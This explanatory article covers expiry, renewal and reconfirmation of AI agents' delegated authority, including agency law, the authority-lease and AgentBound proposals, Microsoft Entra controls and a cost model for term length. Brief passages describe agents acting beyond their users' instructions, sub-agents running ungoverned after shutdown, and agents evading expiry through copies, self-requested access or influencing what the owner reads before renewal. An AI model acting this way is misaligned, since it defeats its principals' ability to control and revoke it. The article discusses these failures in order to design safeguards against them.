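# Sunset, renewal and reconfirmation requirements for AI agents' delegated authority

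## What it means for an AI agent's authority to expire

An AI agent is software that takes actions for someone. It can log in to accounts, move money, place orders and agree to terms, often for months with little supervision. A sunset requirement ends that authority on a set date unless a person decides to extend it. End dates have long been used for some statutes, licences and family trusts. The reason for doing the same with AI agents is that software keeps using a permission for as long as the permission works, even if the person who gave it no longer wants that, has forgotten giving it, or has died.

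Joan Pettit, a hypothetical owner of a small bakery, gives an agent the power in January to manage her savings, pay her household and business bills, and sign contracts with suppliers for up to $5,000 each. She reads its weekly reports through February, then stops because they are dull and correct. Nobody set an end date, and three years later the agent is still using all three powers.

Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* relays an Axios report that third-party agents are operating inside customers' accounts and that some appear to have acted independently of their users' instructions. Axios based its report on unnamed sources at several banks. Under the Engadget article's interpretation of US law, a customer who gives an agent their login would probably bear any loss, because sharing it counts as voluntary.

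### Principal, agent and mandate

Joan is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Lawyers have long used the word *agent* for human beings and companies. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's digest of US common law. Under its definition, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus* (Wee) reports that Deborah DeMott, who served as the Restatement's Reporter, regards agentic AI as an instrumentality and not as an agent in the common-law sense. Agency law therefore supplies analogies for AI systems more than rules. In writing about AI, "agent" on its own means the software, so writers have to specify when they mean a human agent.

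A *mandate* is the record of what an agent may do for its principal, within what limits and until when. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, adds that the principal creates this record by authorising the agent and can withdraw it. Ferreira also distinguishes withdrawing a mandate, which ends the agent's right to act for the principal, from shutting the agent down, which stops it from running. Different parties can hold these two powers, as when a vendor operates the software and a customer controls the mandate. Joan's agent could lose all authority over her money and still be running the next day with her passwords in its memory.

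An end date on an agent's authority to make payments has no effect unless the bank, or some software between the agent and the bank, reads the date and refuses payments after it. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, warn that without access controls and authorisation checks, systems do whatever they are technically able to do, whether or not it is permitted. A date is easy to check. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats time limits as one kind of condition that an access-control program can test, like a rule that confines an agent to one region.

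### How a mandate goes stale

A *stale mandate* is one that is still in force but that its principal would no longer grant. Joan's mandate could go stale because she changes her mind. Suppose that in the second year she decides to sell the bakery and wants her savings in cash. She tells her accountant and her sister but does not think to tell the agent, which keeps buying funds and signs a twelve-month contract for flour.

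Joan's wishes may also stay the same while the agent changes. As Wee points out, an agent can keep its account, credentials and spending limit while its model, instructions, memory and tools change. Its circumstances can change too, such as when a supplier gets a new owner or the bank changes its fees. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it "authorization decay" when valid authority becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as work goes on. This can happen within a single task if a permission fits the first step but not a later one.

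Joan may also die, and the agent will keep paying her bills out of what is now her estate. Agency law generally ends a human agent's authority at some point after the principal's death, but a program will carry on if nobody informs it of the death. At least one company has described software designed to do so. *Big Tech is Becoming the Executor of the Dead* (Bennett and Bennett, 2026) discusses a US patent that Meta obtained in late December 2025 for a system that simulates an absent social media user, including "if the user is deceased". The patent doesn't establish that Meta has a product, and it concerns likes and comments rather than money, but it does show that engineers can build an agent that acts in a person's name after that person has died.

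### Who has to act

A mandate *expires* when it ends at a set date or event without anyone having to act. Someone *revokes* it by deciding to end it before then. Both leave Joan's agent without authority, but they differ in what happens if she does nothing. A mandate with an expiry ends unless somebody chooses to continue it, while one that runs until revoked keeps the agent working until somebody notices a problem, traces it to the agent and withdraws the authority.

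The classic argument for expiry concerns laws. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson held that every constitution and every law should lapse after nineteen years. He wrote that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" to a fixed term, because a majority cannot always get its way fairly. The people cannot assemble, factions take over the public councils, bribery corrupts them, and various checks stand in the way of every proposal. These obstacles can keep a bad law in force, since a law with no expiry date needs no vote to continue.

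In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that the same obstacles would block the renewal of good laws. He preferred the doctrine of tacit assent, which infers consent when nobody expressly dissents. A mandate with no end date relies on the same inference.

Neither Jefferson's nor Madison's argument applies to Joan unchanged. No faction can stop her from revoking the agent's mandate, which she could do alone in a few minutes. But she has no reason to check it, since she no longer reads the reports and nothing alerts her when the mandate is out of date. Jefferson's conclusion therefore holds for her, but because of inattention rather than politics. Madison's defence of tacit assent is weaker in her case, because it relied on the impracticality of asking every citizen about every law, and asking Joan is easy (at least while she has one agent and not forty). His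 warning about renewal still applies, because an *accidental lapse*, the expiry of a mandate that its principal wanted to continue, could leave Joan's electricity bill unpaid while she is in hospital.

A delegation that expires still needs to be revocable. If the agent starts draining the savings account in its second week, the user needs a way to stop it before the delegation ends in December. Under the design in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a delegation lapses at a fixed time, but explicit revocation can end it sooner if the agent misbehaves. *Delegation Rights* (2026) goes further and treats revocability as essential to delegation, because an arrangement without it begins to resemble a transfer of the account. On that view, revocation should also cancel live credentials and halt automated actions already in the queue. Expiry would have to do the same to be effective.

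The legal rule of *apparent authority* can bind a principal even after an agent's authority has expired or been revoked, if an outsider reasonably believes the agent is still authorised. A flour merchant who has dealt with Joan's agent for two years might hold her to a contract that the agent signed after its mandate ended. A fixed date has an advantage because Joan can tell the merchant about it at the outset, whereas he can learn of a revocation only later.

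### Renewal by a person and refresh by software

*Renewal* is a decision by an entitled living person to give a mandate a further term. *Reconfirmation* is a lighter act, in which the person affirms that an existing mandate should continue unchanged. Joan renews if she reviews the agent's actions each January and grants it another year, perhaps with a lower spending limit. She reconfirms if she replies to a message in July to say that the arrangement still suits her. In an *automatic refresh*, software replaces an expiring credential with no human decision.

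Refreshing an agent's credentials is different from renewing its authority, but the two are easy to confuse because much software already runs on short-lived credentials. OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol, lets a person give one application access to an account held with another company. The application receives a temporary access token and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. *Refresh Tokens*, a guide to the protocol, gives an example in which the access token lasts 3,600 seconds and the application then obtains another without the user's interaction. At that rate, Joan's agent would go through 8,760 access tokens a year without Joan deciding anything. This arrangement would satisfy a rule that required only short terms.

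The engineers who maintain OAuth also distinguish a user's authorisation from the refresh tokens issued under it. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. It defines authorisation as the permission that the account's owner grants, and specifies that refresh tokens neither grant nor renew it. An earlier version (IETF, 2025) already required a refresh token to expire no later than the user's authorisation, and treated the user's renewal of that authorisation as a separate event. OAuth 2.0 itself set no rule on this and, as IETF engineers note, describes refresh tokens only as "typically long-lasting".

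*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design with both kinds of time limit. The owner signs a standing delegation with a fixed end date, and the software derives a short-lived credential from it for each cycle of work. The short lifetime limits what a thief could do with a stolen credential. Only the delegation's end date requires a person to decide again whether the agent should keep its authority.

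### Older arrangements that end by themselves

A sunset clause ends a statute or a public body on a stated date unless the legislature extends it. Texas applies sunset clauses to most of its state bodies, which are generally abolished after twelve years unless lawmakers vote to keep them, though such reviews have a mixed record.

A renewable licence, such as a broadcaster's, lets its holder do something for a fixed term. To continue, the holder applies for renewal, often with evidence that it still meets the conditions, and a separate authority decides whether to grant it.

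In a trust, a trustee manages property for other people under terms that the founder wrote. A time-limited trust ends on a date or at an event specified in those terms, such as a child's twenty-fifth birthday, and the trustee hands over the property. Many legal systems have also capped how long a trust may last.

These models differ in who must act for an arrangement to continue. Under a sunset clause, the body that made the law must act again, which is closest to Joan's position. Under a licence, the holder must ask for renewal, so if Joan's agent were the holder, it would be writing the case for its own continuation. Usually nobody has to renew a trust, because its founder means it to work without further attention, often after death. The end date stops the founder's wishes from governing the property for good.

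### What changes when the holder is software

Human agents resign, retire and die, which limits how long their authority can last. Kolt explains that under the Restatement, authority may also end once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. A bookkeeper who read Joan's obituary would stop writing cheques. Agents built on current language models can ask questions and flag odd events, so Bucci and Lu go too far in holding that automated systems do not replicate this kind of judgment. Still, Joan has no assurance that her agent will ask the right question. Fines and prison help keep a bookkeeper careful, but they would not obviously deter an AI agent, which, as Kolt notes, does not by default value money or freedom.

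A developer can also duplicate a trained system at will, and an agent may start helpers of its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running "invisibly and ungoverned". Joan's end date therefore has to apply to the mandate rather than to one running program, so that every copy and every helper loses its authority at the same moment.

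A term set in months gives Joan a date on which to decide whether to renew an agent's authority, but it doesn't limit how much the agent does before then. In the time a bookkeeper takes to make a few hundred payments, an agent could make many thousands, and on the renewal date Joan would face a log too long to read. Kolt argues that monitoring is costly when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and that relying on human oversight undercuts the reason for using them.

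### Why a living person has to decide

In his letter, Jefferson based the expiry of laws on the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", and that the dead have neither powers nor rights over it. Usufruct is the right to use and enjoy property that one does not own. He arrived at nineteen years by calculating from a French mortality table that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months. After that, most of the people whose will gave a law its force would be dead.

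An agent's authority should likewise be overseen by someone who can still judge it and who bears its effects. Joan can take in new facts, regret her instructions and refuse another term. If the agent signs a bad contract, she pays for it, so she has a reason to judge carefully. After her death, she can neither judge the agent's authority nor bear its effects. Another AI system might well review the log more thoroughly than she could, but it would not be risking its own money.

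Another reason to keep a person at the top is that, in Bucci and Lu's account, an automated system generates no authority of its own and only exercises what a principal has granted. If two agents could renew each other's mandates, they could keep doing so long after the last person who wanted either of them had gone. Ferreira classes an agent as autonomous when no principal retains authority over its behaviour, even if a person originally set its goals. Joan's agent would arguably become autonomous in this sense when she died, unless someone else then had the power to revoke its authority.

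A company can continue after the employees who set up its agents leave or change jobs. A *sponsor*, a named person in the organisation, answers for an agent and decides whether to renew its authority.

Critics can raise two main objections to such a scheme. The first is that expiry destroys the value of long-term commitments. A miller who would cut his price for a five-year contract may not offer it to an agent whose authority ends in twelve months, and Madison feared that laws with fixed terms would depress the value of property and discourage steady work. The second is that a capable agent might get around the expiry. It might keep acting after its end date through copies or credentials that the expiry doesn't cover, or influence what Joan reads before she decides, to get her to renew.

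## Designs proposed and in use for renewable agent authority

The strength of each objection depends on details that the word "expiry" leaves open. The miller can't price a contract with a twelve-month agent without some idea of how likely renewal is. It is also hard to say how an agent might get around its end date without knowing which permissions end then. Existing designs differ on both points, and on who grants the authority, what the record contains, who can extend the authority and what happens if that person does nothing.

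### A lease that a named owner has to revalidate

An August 2026 op-ed in Cyber Daily, an Australian security news site, made the simplest proposal, an "authority lease" for every AI agent that a company has in live use. The company permits the agent to do a defined job for a defined period. The authority expires at the end of that period unless a named human owner revalidates it.

A lease records five things:

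- the human owner who answers for the agent's behaviour
- a narrow business purpose, written in ordinary language
- the systems, data and actions open to the agent
- a fixed date
- the evidence needed for renewal, such as completed tasks, exceptions, human interventions, security alerts or changes in the workflow

Joan's mandate would probably fail on the purpose requirement alone. Managing savings, paying bills and signing supplier contracts are three jobs, so she would need three leases. Separate leases would have helped her in the second year, when she decided to sell the bakery, because she could have let the savings lease expire without stopping the electricity payments.

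Many companies already review who has access to what. According to Cyber Daily, these reviews often check whether a permission still exists and whether someone can justify it. A lease reverses the burden, because access ends unless someone decides to continue it. The op-ed warns that people stop noticing an automated process once it has worked for several weeks, and that an agent which began as a pilot drifts into more consequential work. Joan stopped reading her agent's reports after two months for much the same reason.

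The proposal has a loophole, however, because it allows the date in the lease to be "a fixed expiration or review date". If the owner forgets the date, an agent with an expiration date stops, but one with a review date keeps running. The company is then back to the kind of review that the lease was meant to replace.

The op-ed suggests starting with a trial in which a company gives three agents a 30-day lease each. Five days before renewal, the owner of each agent answers four questions:

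- Does the company still want the job done that it set the agent up to do?
- Could the agent now manage with fewer permissions?
- When did people have to step in, and what exceptions came up?
- How badly would a mistake by the agent tomorrow hurt the business?

A reviewer can answer the question about interventions from a log, but only someone who knows the business can say whether the purpose still holds. The question about impact is useful even when renewal is certain, because an owner who imagines a bad payment run may lower the spending limit before signing.

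After the renewals, the company counts what changed, including permissions removed, integrations dropped, cases of unclear ownership, agents that staff had to rescue repeatedly and agents that no longer justified their authority. These counts would be hard to interpret, because if an owner removes no permissions, the agent may have had the right ones from the start or the owner may have approved the renewal without looking. Monthly leases would require about 36 decisions a year for three agents and about 2,400 for 200 agents, which could cause approval fatigue.

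The op-ed reports no results from this or any other trial. It also doesn't specify what would enforce the end date, who would make the decision if the owner were away for those five days, or what would happen to a half-finished task.

### One signature above many short permissions

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* sets out a framework, *AgentBound*, that covers enforcement in more detail. Two of the paper's three authors work at eBay. The paper starts from the observation that ordinary authorisation systems assume a person is present when a session begins. An agent can start itself with nobody present, and its owner's rules may have changed since its last run.

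AgentBound pairs the owner's standing delegation with short-lived credentials called *task delegations*. The standing delegation contains the agent's identity, its maximum scope, its run schedule, a hard expiry and the owner's cryptographic signature. The agent can't use this document directly at a bank or a shop. It needs a task delegation, which has its own identifier, a narrower scope, a time of issue, a short expiry and a reference to the version of the owner's rules then in force.

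Suppose Joan signs a one-year standing delegation for an agent that pays bills every morning. Over the year, the software issues 365 task delegations, each with a new date, all under the one delegation she signed. An auditor who looked only at the task delegations would see authority that never lasted more than a day, and could easily conclude that Joan was supervising the agent closely.

After the hard expiry, the software has no valid delegation from which to issue further permissions, so the agent loses its authority if Joan does nothing. The paper describes no renewal step, advance notice, review of the past year or grace period. Joan would presumably sign a new standing delegation based on whatever information she had.

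The design also leaves a small gap, because a task delegation issued minutes before the standing delegation's hard expiry could outlast it unless the software shortened the task delegation to match. The paper derives each task delegation from the limits of the standing one but doesn't explicitly address this case. The IETF draft on OAuth closes the equivalent gap for refresh tokens.

Joan can change the agent's rules between signatures. AgentBound stores them in a signed document called a behavioural constitution and fetches the latest version before each cycle. If she lowers a payment limit in May, the lower limit applies from the next morning without a new delegation. She can't use the rules to widen the agent's authority, because the software checks each action against the delegation, her rules and the receiving site's description of what the action does, then applies the strictest result.

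The refresh, which the paper describes as keeping policy fresh, confirms only that nobody has replaced Joan's rules. The latest version may be years old. If she wrote it in January and never looked at it again, the software would still fetch it every morning and treat it as current. She has to consider whether she still agrees with the rules only when the standing delegation runs out.

A person may also have to approve individual actions during the term. In the paper's sample record, an advertising agent proposes to launch a campaign. The delegation permits the launch, but the owner's rules require review, so it must wait for a person's approval. That approval satisfies the rule for this launch only and does not change the delegation's scope.

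The sample record is called a governance receipt. The agent and the AgentBound service both sign one for every action, and it identifies the delegation, the version of the rules and the outcome. Receipts could supply much of the renewal evidence that the authority lease requires, since Joan could count the actions that needed review instead of relying on the agent's weekly summary. But the scheme assumes that every consequential action passes through the service and that nobody has stolen the signing keys. If the agent found another route to her bank, the payments it made that way would leave no receipt, and Joan would see no sign of them in the record at renewal.

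The paper gives no empirical results and leaves them to a future release. It describes a benchmark that would measure, among other things, how often AgentBound reaches the correct verdict and what share of forbidden actions get through. None of the benchmark's five groups of scenarios is devoted to renewal. Good scores would therefore be evidence that AgentBound can enforce limits during a term, but little evidence that owners renew the right delegations.

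### Access that ends unless a sponsor asks for more

Microsoft already sells a system with end dates for AI agents. Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft lists as generally available, gives agents their own accounts in Microsoft Entra, the company's service for controlling who may log in to what.

The part of Entra closest to a renewable mandate is the *access package*, a bundle of permissions that a company assigns as a unit. According to Microsoft's overview of governing agents' accounts, a package can include membership of security groups, permission to use the data and functions of particular applications, and administrative roles in Entra. An administrator can assign a package to an agent directly, or the agent, its sponsor or its owner can request one. Requests go to the approvers the company has designated for that package.

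Suppose the mill that sells Joan her flour runs an invoicing agent. The agent has a package that gives it access to the customer ledger until 31 March, and Tom, the credit controller, is the agent's sponsor. As the date approaches, Entra notifies Tom. He can let the package expire or, if company policy allows, request an extension. His request can start a new round of approval in which, for example, the finance director confirms that the agent still needs the ledger. If Tom ignores the notices, the agent loses access on 31 March.

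Two people consider the extension when fresh approval is switched on, while one owner decides under the authority lease or AgentBound. The second person may know less about the agent than Tom does, but has less reason to renew it for convenience.

This protection depends on settings a company has to choose. Microsoft's workshop guidance, *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*, warns that permissions granted directly to an agent persist indefinitely and bypass approval. It recommends packages because their expiry forces someone to justify the access again. If the mill's administrator had skipped the package and given the agent direct access to the ledger, Tom would never have received a notice.

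A company can close that gap with an internal rule that makes the optional end date compulsory. *Control 2.26*, a third-party template for financial firms, sets a maximum expiry period for the access packages of agents in two of its zones. Renewal requires active approval by a human and a documented business justification. The template isn't Microsoft policy and binds only those who adopt it.

When a package expires, the agent loses only the access in that package. It keeps its account, any permissions inherited from its blueprint (the template from which Entra creates agent accounts), and any permissions an administrator granted directly. The mill's agent might lose access to the ledger on 31 March and still be able to email customers about their debts. To make the whole mandate expire, a company would have to put all of the agent's access into packages with end dates, or disable its account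 the day the package expires.

Because an agent can request its own package, the arrangement also partly resembles a licence, where the holder applies to continue. If Tom lets the ledger access lapse, Microsoft's overview mentions no rule against the agent requesting it again the next morning. Only an approver could then stop the agent from regaining access, and the approver might not know that Tom had let it end on purpose. If a company set up a package that needed no approval, the agent could regain access to the ledger without any human decision.

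Entra sends its notices to the agent's sponsor, if it has one. When a sponsor leaves the organisation, sponsorship passes automatically to that person's manager, who may never have heard of the agent. If the agent has no sponsor, its access can end with no warning to the people who rely on it.

### Reconfirmation and inactivity

An access package covers one bundle of permissions, but a company may also want someone to confirm from time to time that the agent itself should still exist. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) told customers at an online event that organisations could require sponsors or owners to review and verify their agents periodically. Companies did these reviews manually at the time, and Microsoft planned to automate more of the work.

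Microsoft has since documented lifecycle policies for agent accounts. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party log of changes to the company's documentation, lists the policies' features as periodic reconfirmation, minimum sponsor requirements, monitoring for inactivity, notifications, grace periods and enforcement actions. The log doesn't include the interval between reconfirmations or what happens by default when nobody responds. If the account is disabled, the policy works as a sunset, but if the only result is another email, the agent keeps its authority until someone objects.

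Microsoft's workshop material *Configure and Apply Agent Lifecycle Management* states that "a lifecycle policy without enforcement is a document" and that agents that fail a compliance review may be blocked or deleted. It warns that this will affect the people who depend on those agents.

Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*, describes a related feature, the default inactivity policy. It notifies an agent's owners and sponsors after 60 days without activity, disables the account after 90 days and deletes it after 455, so a disabled account can remain for a year before deletion. The policy is free to every Entra customer, but an administrator has to switch it on, and nobody can change the periods. As of 29 October 2026, lifecycle policies were still in preview, without a service-level agreement, and Microsoft did not recommend them for production work.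 Bradley advises companies to turn on the inactivity policy anyway.

The 60- and 90-day periods run from the agent's last activity, not from the last time a person approved it. Joan's agent pays bills every week, so it would never trigger the 60-day notice, even if she had been dead for two years. The policy catches abandoned agents that have stopped working, but it does nothing about agents still acting on a stale mandate, which is when a stale mandate is most dangerous.

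An inactivity policy can also disable agents that people still want. Bradley gives the example of an agent used only for an annual process, which would look abandoned for most of the year. An administrator can exclude such agents from the policy, but they then have no inactivity check. For identities with no owner or sponsor, the administrator can name a fallback recipient for the notices, such as a group mailbox. Somebody is then more likely to see the warning, but no particular person has to act on it.

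*Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a September entry in the same change log, records that sponsors can disable agent identities but can't enable or restore them. Bradley reports that only an owner or administrator can recover a disabled agent. However, Microsoft's overview still lists enabling agents among the things that sponsors and owners can do, so the documentation isn't fully consistent. The restriction is sensible for a sunset scheme because if Tom is worried about the invoicing agent, he can stop it immediately on his own, but he needs someone else to restart it.

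An agent's owner in Microsoft Entra is usually its technical administrator, but Microsoft also allows the owner to be a service principal, an account used by a program, so that companies can automate agent management. Owners can re-enable disabled agents and add or replace sponsors. In principle, a program could therefore switch an agent back on after its human sponsor had disabled it, or give the agent a different sponsor. A company that wants a person to have the final say would have to reserve the owner role for people.

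### Which designs need a living person

By definition, only the named human owner can revalidate the authority lease, so renewal requires a living person. AgentBound instead requires the owner's signature, which proves only that someone, or some program, had the key. If the owner died and left her key on the computer where the agent runs, a new standing delegation could carry her valid signature even though no living person signed it. The AgentBound paper assumes that keys stay secure and includes no check that the owner is alive.

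In Entra, a human sponsor must request an extension of an access package, but if the agent submits a new request instead, a person is involved only if the package has a human approver. An agent that works regularly avoids the inactivity policy without anyone's consent. Periodic reconfirmation requires a response from a responsible party, but if the company lets owners respond, the owner may be a program. Of the Entra arrangements, *Control 2.26* is closest to the authority lease because it combines a mandatory end date with human approval.

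| Design | Who grants authority | What ends it | Who can continue it | If nobody acts | Is a living person needed to continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority lease (proposal) | The company, with a named human owner | The date in the lease | The named owner | Authority ends, if the date is an expiry date and not a review date | Yes |
| AgentBound standing delegation (proposal) | The owner, by signature | A hard expiry, or earlier revocation | The owner, presumably by signing again | The software can issue no more task delegations | Yes in principle, but the software checks only the signature |
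| AgentBound task delegation (proposal) | Software, under the standing delegation | A short expiry in each cycle | Software | Software issues another in the next cycle | No |
| Entra access package with an end date (in use) | An approver or administrator | The end date, or removal of the package | The sponsor, often with fresh approval | The agent loses the access in that package | Yes for an extension; for a new request by the agent, only if a person must approve it |
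| Entra package under *Control 2.26* (template) | A human approver | A compulsory maximum term | A human approver, with a written justification | The agent loses the access in that package | Yes |
| Entra periodic reconfirmation (preview) | The company | An enforcement action | A sponsor or owner | Depends on the policy's enforcement settings | Not always, since an owner can be a program |
| Entra inactivity policy (preview) | Grants nothing; applies to existing accounts | 90 days without activity | The agent, by staying active | An active agent continues; an idle one is disabled, then deleted | No |

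## How long a mandate should run before renewal

Most of these designs let the owner choose the length of the term. Cyber Daily suggests 30 days for a trial, while AgentBound lets the owner set the hard expiry to any date. A short term means the owner spends more time on reviews, and a long one leaves an outdated mandate in force for longer. If the owner can roughly estimate the review time and the harm an outdated mandate could do, they can work out a sensible term.

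### Balancing reviews against staleness

The calculation below is an illustration with invented figures, not a published model. It uses four quantities:

- T, the length of the term in days
- c, the cost of one renewal
- λ (lambda), the chance per day that the mandate becomes stale
- h, the harm that a stale mandate does per day until the next renewal

Joan pays c once every T days, so renewals cost her c/T a day. The chance that the mandate goes stale during a term is roughly λT. Staleness is about equally likely to begin on any day, so on average it begins halfway through and lasts T/2 days until the renewal. The expected harm per term is therefore λT × h × T/2, which comes to λhT/2 a day. Adding the two costs gives:

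cost per day = c/T + λhT/2

As the term gets longer, the first part falls and the second rises. Their total is lowest where they are equal, at T = √(2c/(λh)).

Suppose a proper review costs Joan $200, counting her own time and her accountant's fee. Her mandate has a 0.002 chance of going stale each day, or about once in 500 days, and a stale mandate costs her $50 a day. Her best term is then about 63 days.

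| Term | Renewals, per day | Staleness, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $28.57 | $0.35 | $28.92 |
| 30 days | $6.67 | $1.50 | $8.17 |
| 63 days | $3.17 | $3.15 | $6.32 |
| 90 days | $2.22 | $4.50 | $6.72 |
| 365 days | $0.55 | $18.25 | $18.80 |

Joan only needs to get close to the best term. A 90-day term costs her only 40 cents a day more than the best one, and a term twice or half as long as the best raises the total cost by 25%. Weekly renewal is expensive because it is too frequent, and yearly renewal because it is too rare.

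The formula is accurate only when λT is small. With yearly renewal, λT is 0.73, but the chance that the mandate goes stale at least once in the year is about 52%, so the exact cost is closer to $15 a day than to the formula's $18.80. At 63 days, the error is about 12 cents a day.

Because the formula takes a square root, the best term changes proportionally less than the figures behind it. Joan might split her mandate into separate leases for paying bills and signing contracts. If stale authority costs her $2 a day for bills and $200 a day for contracts, and the other figures are unchanged, the best terms are about 316 days for the bills and 32 days for the contracts. The contract lease is only ten times shorter, although the daily harm is 100 times greater.

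Joan might also miss a renewal date. If each renewal carries a 5% risk of an accidental lapse that costs $4,000, the expected cost of every renewal rises by $200 and the best term rises to about 89 days. This example doesn't establish how often owners miss such dates, but anything that makes lapses more likely or more costly favours a longer term.

The harm figure should include the risk of attack as well as unwanted purchases. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on long-lived agents succeeded more often when old approvals were still in force, by about 25 percentage points on average in live tests.

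The rate at which mandates go stale is the hardest figure to estimate. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information and permissions between tasks, and found that researchers had concentrated more on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored state than on how agents give it up. A company could estimate the rate from its own renewals. If it reviews 200 agents every 30 days and finds that 12 of the mandates have gone stale since the last review, the rate is 12/(200 × 30), or 0.002 a day. That estimate is too low if the reviewers overlook stale mandates.

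The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily, which fits an agent that buys unwanted funds every day. But once an agent has signed a twelve-month flour contract, Joan owes the money whether her next renewal is a week or two months away. A shorter mandate helps only if the renewal happens to fall before the agent signs.

### When a review misses the problem

So far, Joan has always noticed a stale mandate at the first renewal after it went stale. Suppose instead that she notices with only probability p at each renewal. Each time she misses it, the mandate stays in force for another full term. On average she wrongly renews it 1/p − 1 times, so the stale period averages T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2) days. The second part of the cost becomes λhT(1/p − 1/2).

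If Joan catches staleness one time in four and never lets the mandate lapse by accident, her best term falls from 63 days to about 24, and her cost rises from $6.32 to about $16.73 a day. If she kept the 63-day term, she would pay about $25.30 a day. These figures are somewhat high because the formula is now accurate only if the whole stale period is short compared with the 500 days a mandate typically stays good. With a 24-day term, the stale period averages 84 days, so the formula overstates the harm by about a sixth.

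On these figures, an inattentive owner should renew more often, provided p stays the same when the term gets shorter. It may not, because someone who reads a log carefully every two months may skim it every two weeks.

Suppose Joan's mandates run for 64 days and each review catches half of the problems, so that a stale mandate lasts 96 days on average. She then halves the term to 32 days. If her detection rate stays the same, the stale period falls to 48 days. If the extra reviews halve her detection rate to one in four, the stale period rises to 112 days. She also pays for twice as many reviews, so her total cost rises from about $12.70 to $17.45 a day. Shortening the term makes her worse off whenever her detection rate falls at least in proportion to the term.

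She may save money by spending more on each review instead. If a $400 review caught every stale mandate, she could hold one every 89 days at a total cost of about $8.94 a day. That is little more than half the cost of using the $200 review that catches one in four, even at that review's best interval. The choice of term therefore depends more on how careful real approvers are than on a precise value for λ.

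### Leases on files and terms in loans

Computer scientists Gray and Cheriton (1989) worked out a similar trade-off in *Leases* for permissions that software holds. The paper deals with workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. Local copies save time, but they go out of date when somebody changes the original. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, which lasts a few seconds, nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. When the lease runs out, the workstation must request an extension before it uses its copy again, and it receives the new version if the file has changed.

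If a workstation crashes while it holds a lease, it can't approve changes to the file, so anyone who wants to make one has to wait until the lease expires. Longer leases lengthen that wait, while shorter ones make workstations request extensions more often.

In Gray and Cheriton's model, a workstation that reads a file R times a second under a lease of t seconds sends one request for every 1 + Rt reads. They counted 0.864 reads a second on one workstation while it recompiled a program. At that rate, a ten-second lease needs one request for every 9.6 reads. It cuts the traffic for keeping copies up to date to about a tenth of its level without leases, and leaves the server's total load only 4.5% above what it would be if leases never expired, so a longer lease could reduce the load only slightly further.

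On a slower network, where a message and its reply take a tenth of a second, slightly longer terms work better in the model. Ten-second leases made responses 10.1% slower than leases that never expire, and 30-second leases made them 3.6% slower. Some files should have no lease because many workstations share and often change them. The equivalent for Joan would be a decision so sensitive to circumstances that the agent has to ask her every time.

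Joan can't copy the ten-second term, however. Extending a lease takes only a brief exchange of messages, and the server always has a record of whether the file has changed. Only Joan knows whether her wishes have changed, and asking her costs $200. If a renewal cost a hundredth of a cent, the bakery formula would give a best term of about 64 minutes, close to the one-hour life of the OAuth access token in *Refresh Tokens*. But software that renews at that price does so without asking Joan, so p is zero and the stale period has no limit, however short the term.

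Gray and Cheriton recommended automatic extension for standard system files, which almost nobody changes. The server extends those leases for all workstations at regular intervals. When somebody wants to change a file, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits for the lease to run out. This is efficient for files, but a mandate extended this way would continue until somebody intervened, which is how Joan's original mandate worked.

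Short leases still help make revocation effective. Gray and Cheriton compared their scheme with the Andrew file system, which in effect gave workstations leases that never expired and notified them of changes. A workstation that missed a notice could keep using old data, and Andrew limited the problem by having workstations check in every ten minutes. Joan's revocation might likewise fail to reach a copy of her agent on another machine. If that copy holds a one-hour credential and can no longer get a new one, it loses access within the hour. The bank should check expiry against its own clock rather than the agent's. Gray and Cheriton warn that a holder with a slow clock may keep using an expired lease.

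The economics paper *On the Duration of Agreements* (Harris and Holmstrom, 1987) models contracts between a borrower and a lender to explain why people agree to contracts that cover several periods but still end. It shows that the cost of acquiring information can account for such contracts, and derives how their length depends on that cost and on other conditions.

The cost of a review plays a similar role in Joan's case. If reviews were free, she would review the agent's work every day, but the $200 cost makes a term of several weeks worthwhile. The comparison is loose, because a borrower and a lender each have their own interests, while Joan sets the agent's term alone. Harris and Holmstrom's borrower and lender also live forever, so their model does not cover a principal who dies before the term ends.

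### What happened when website certificates got shorter terms

Website certificates are a large, well-documented case of an industry choosing to shorten terms. A certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm that it has reached the site it requested. Certificate authorities issue each certificate with an expiry date, after checking that the applicant controls the site's domain name.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 in three steps. According to DNSimple's *SSL Certificate Validity Changes*, the maximum has been 200 days since 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. The Forum is a voluntary body of certificate authorities and software makers. Twenty-five authorities voted for the change, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted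 for it.

The Forum's main reason for shorter terms resembles the case against stale mandates. A certificate records facts that were true on the day of issue, and over time it becomes more likely that the domain has changed hands or that somebody else has the key. Shorter terms also limit how long a certificate authority's mistake can do damage, and they let the web change its encryption methods sooner.

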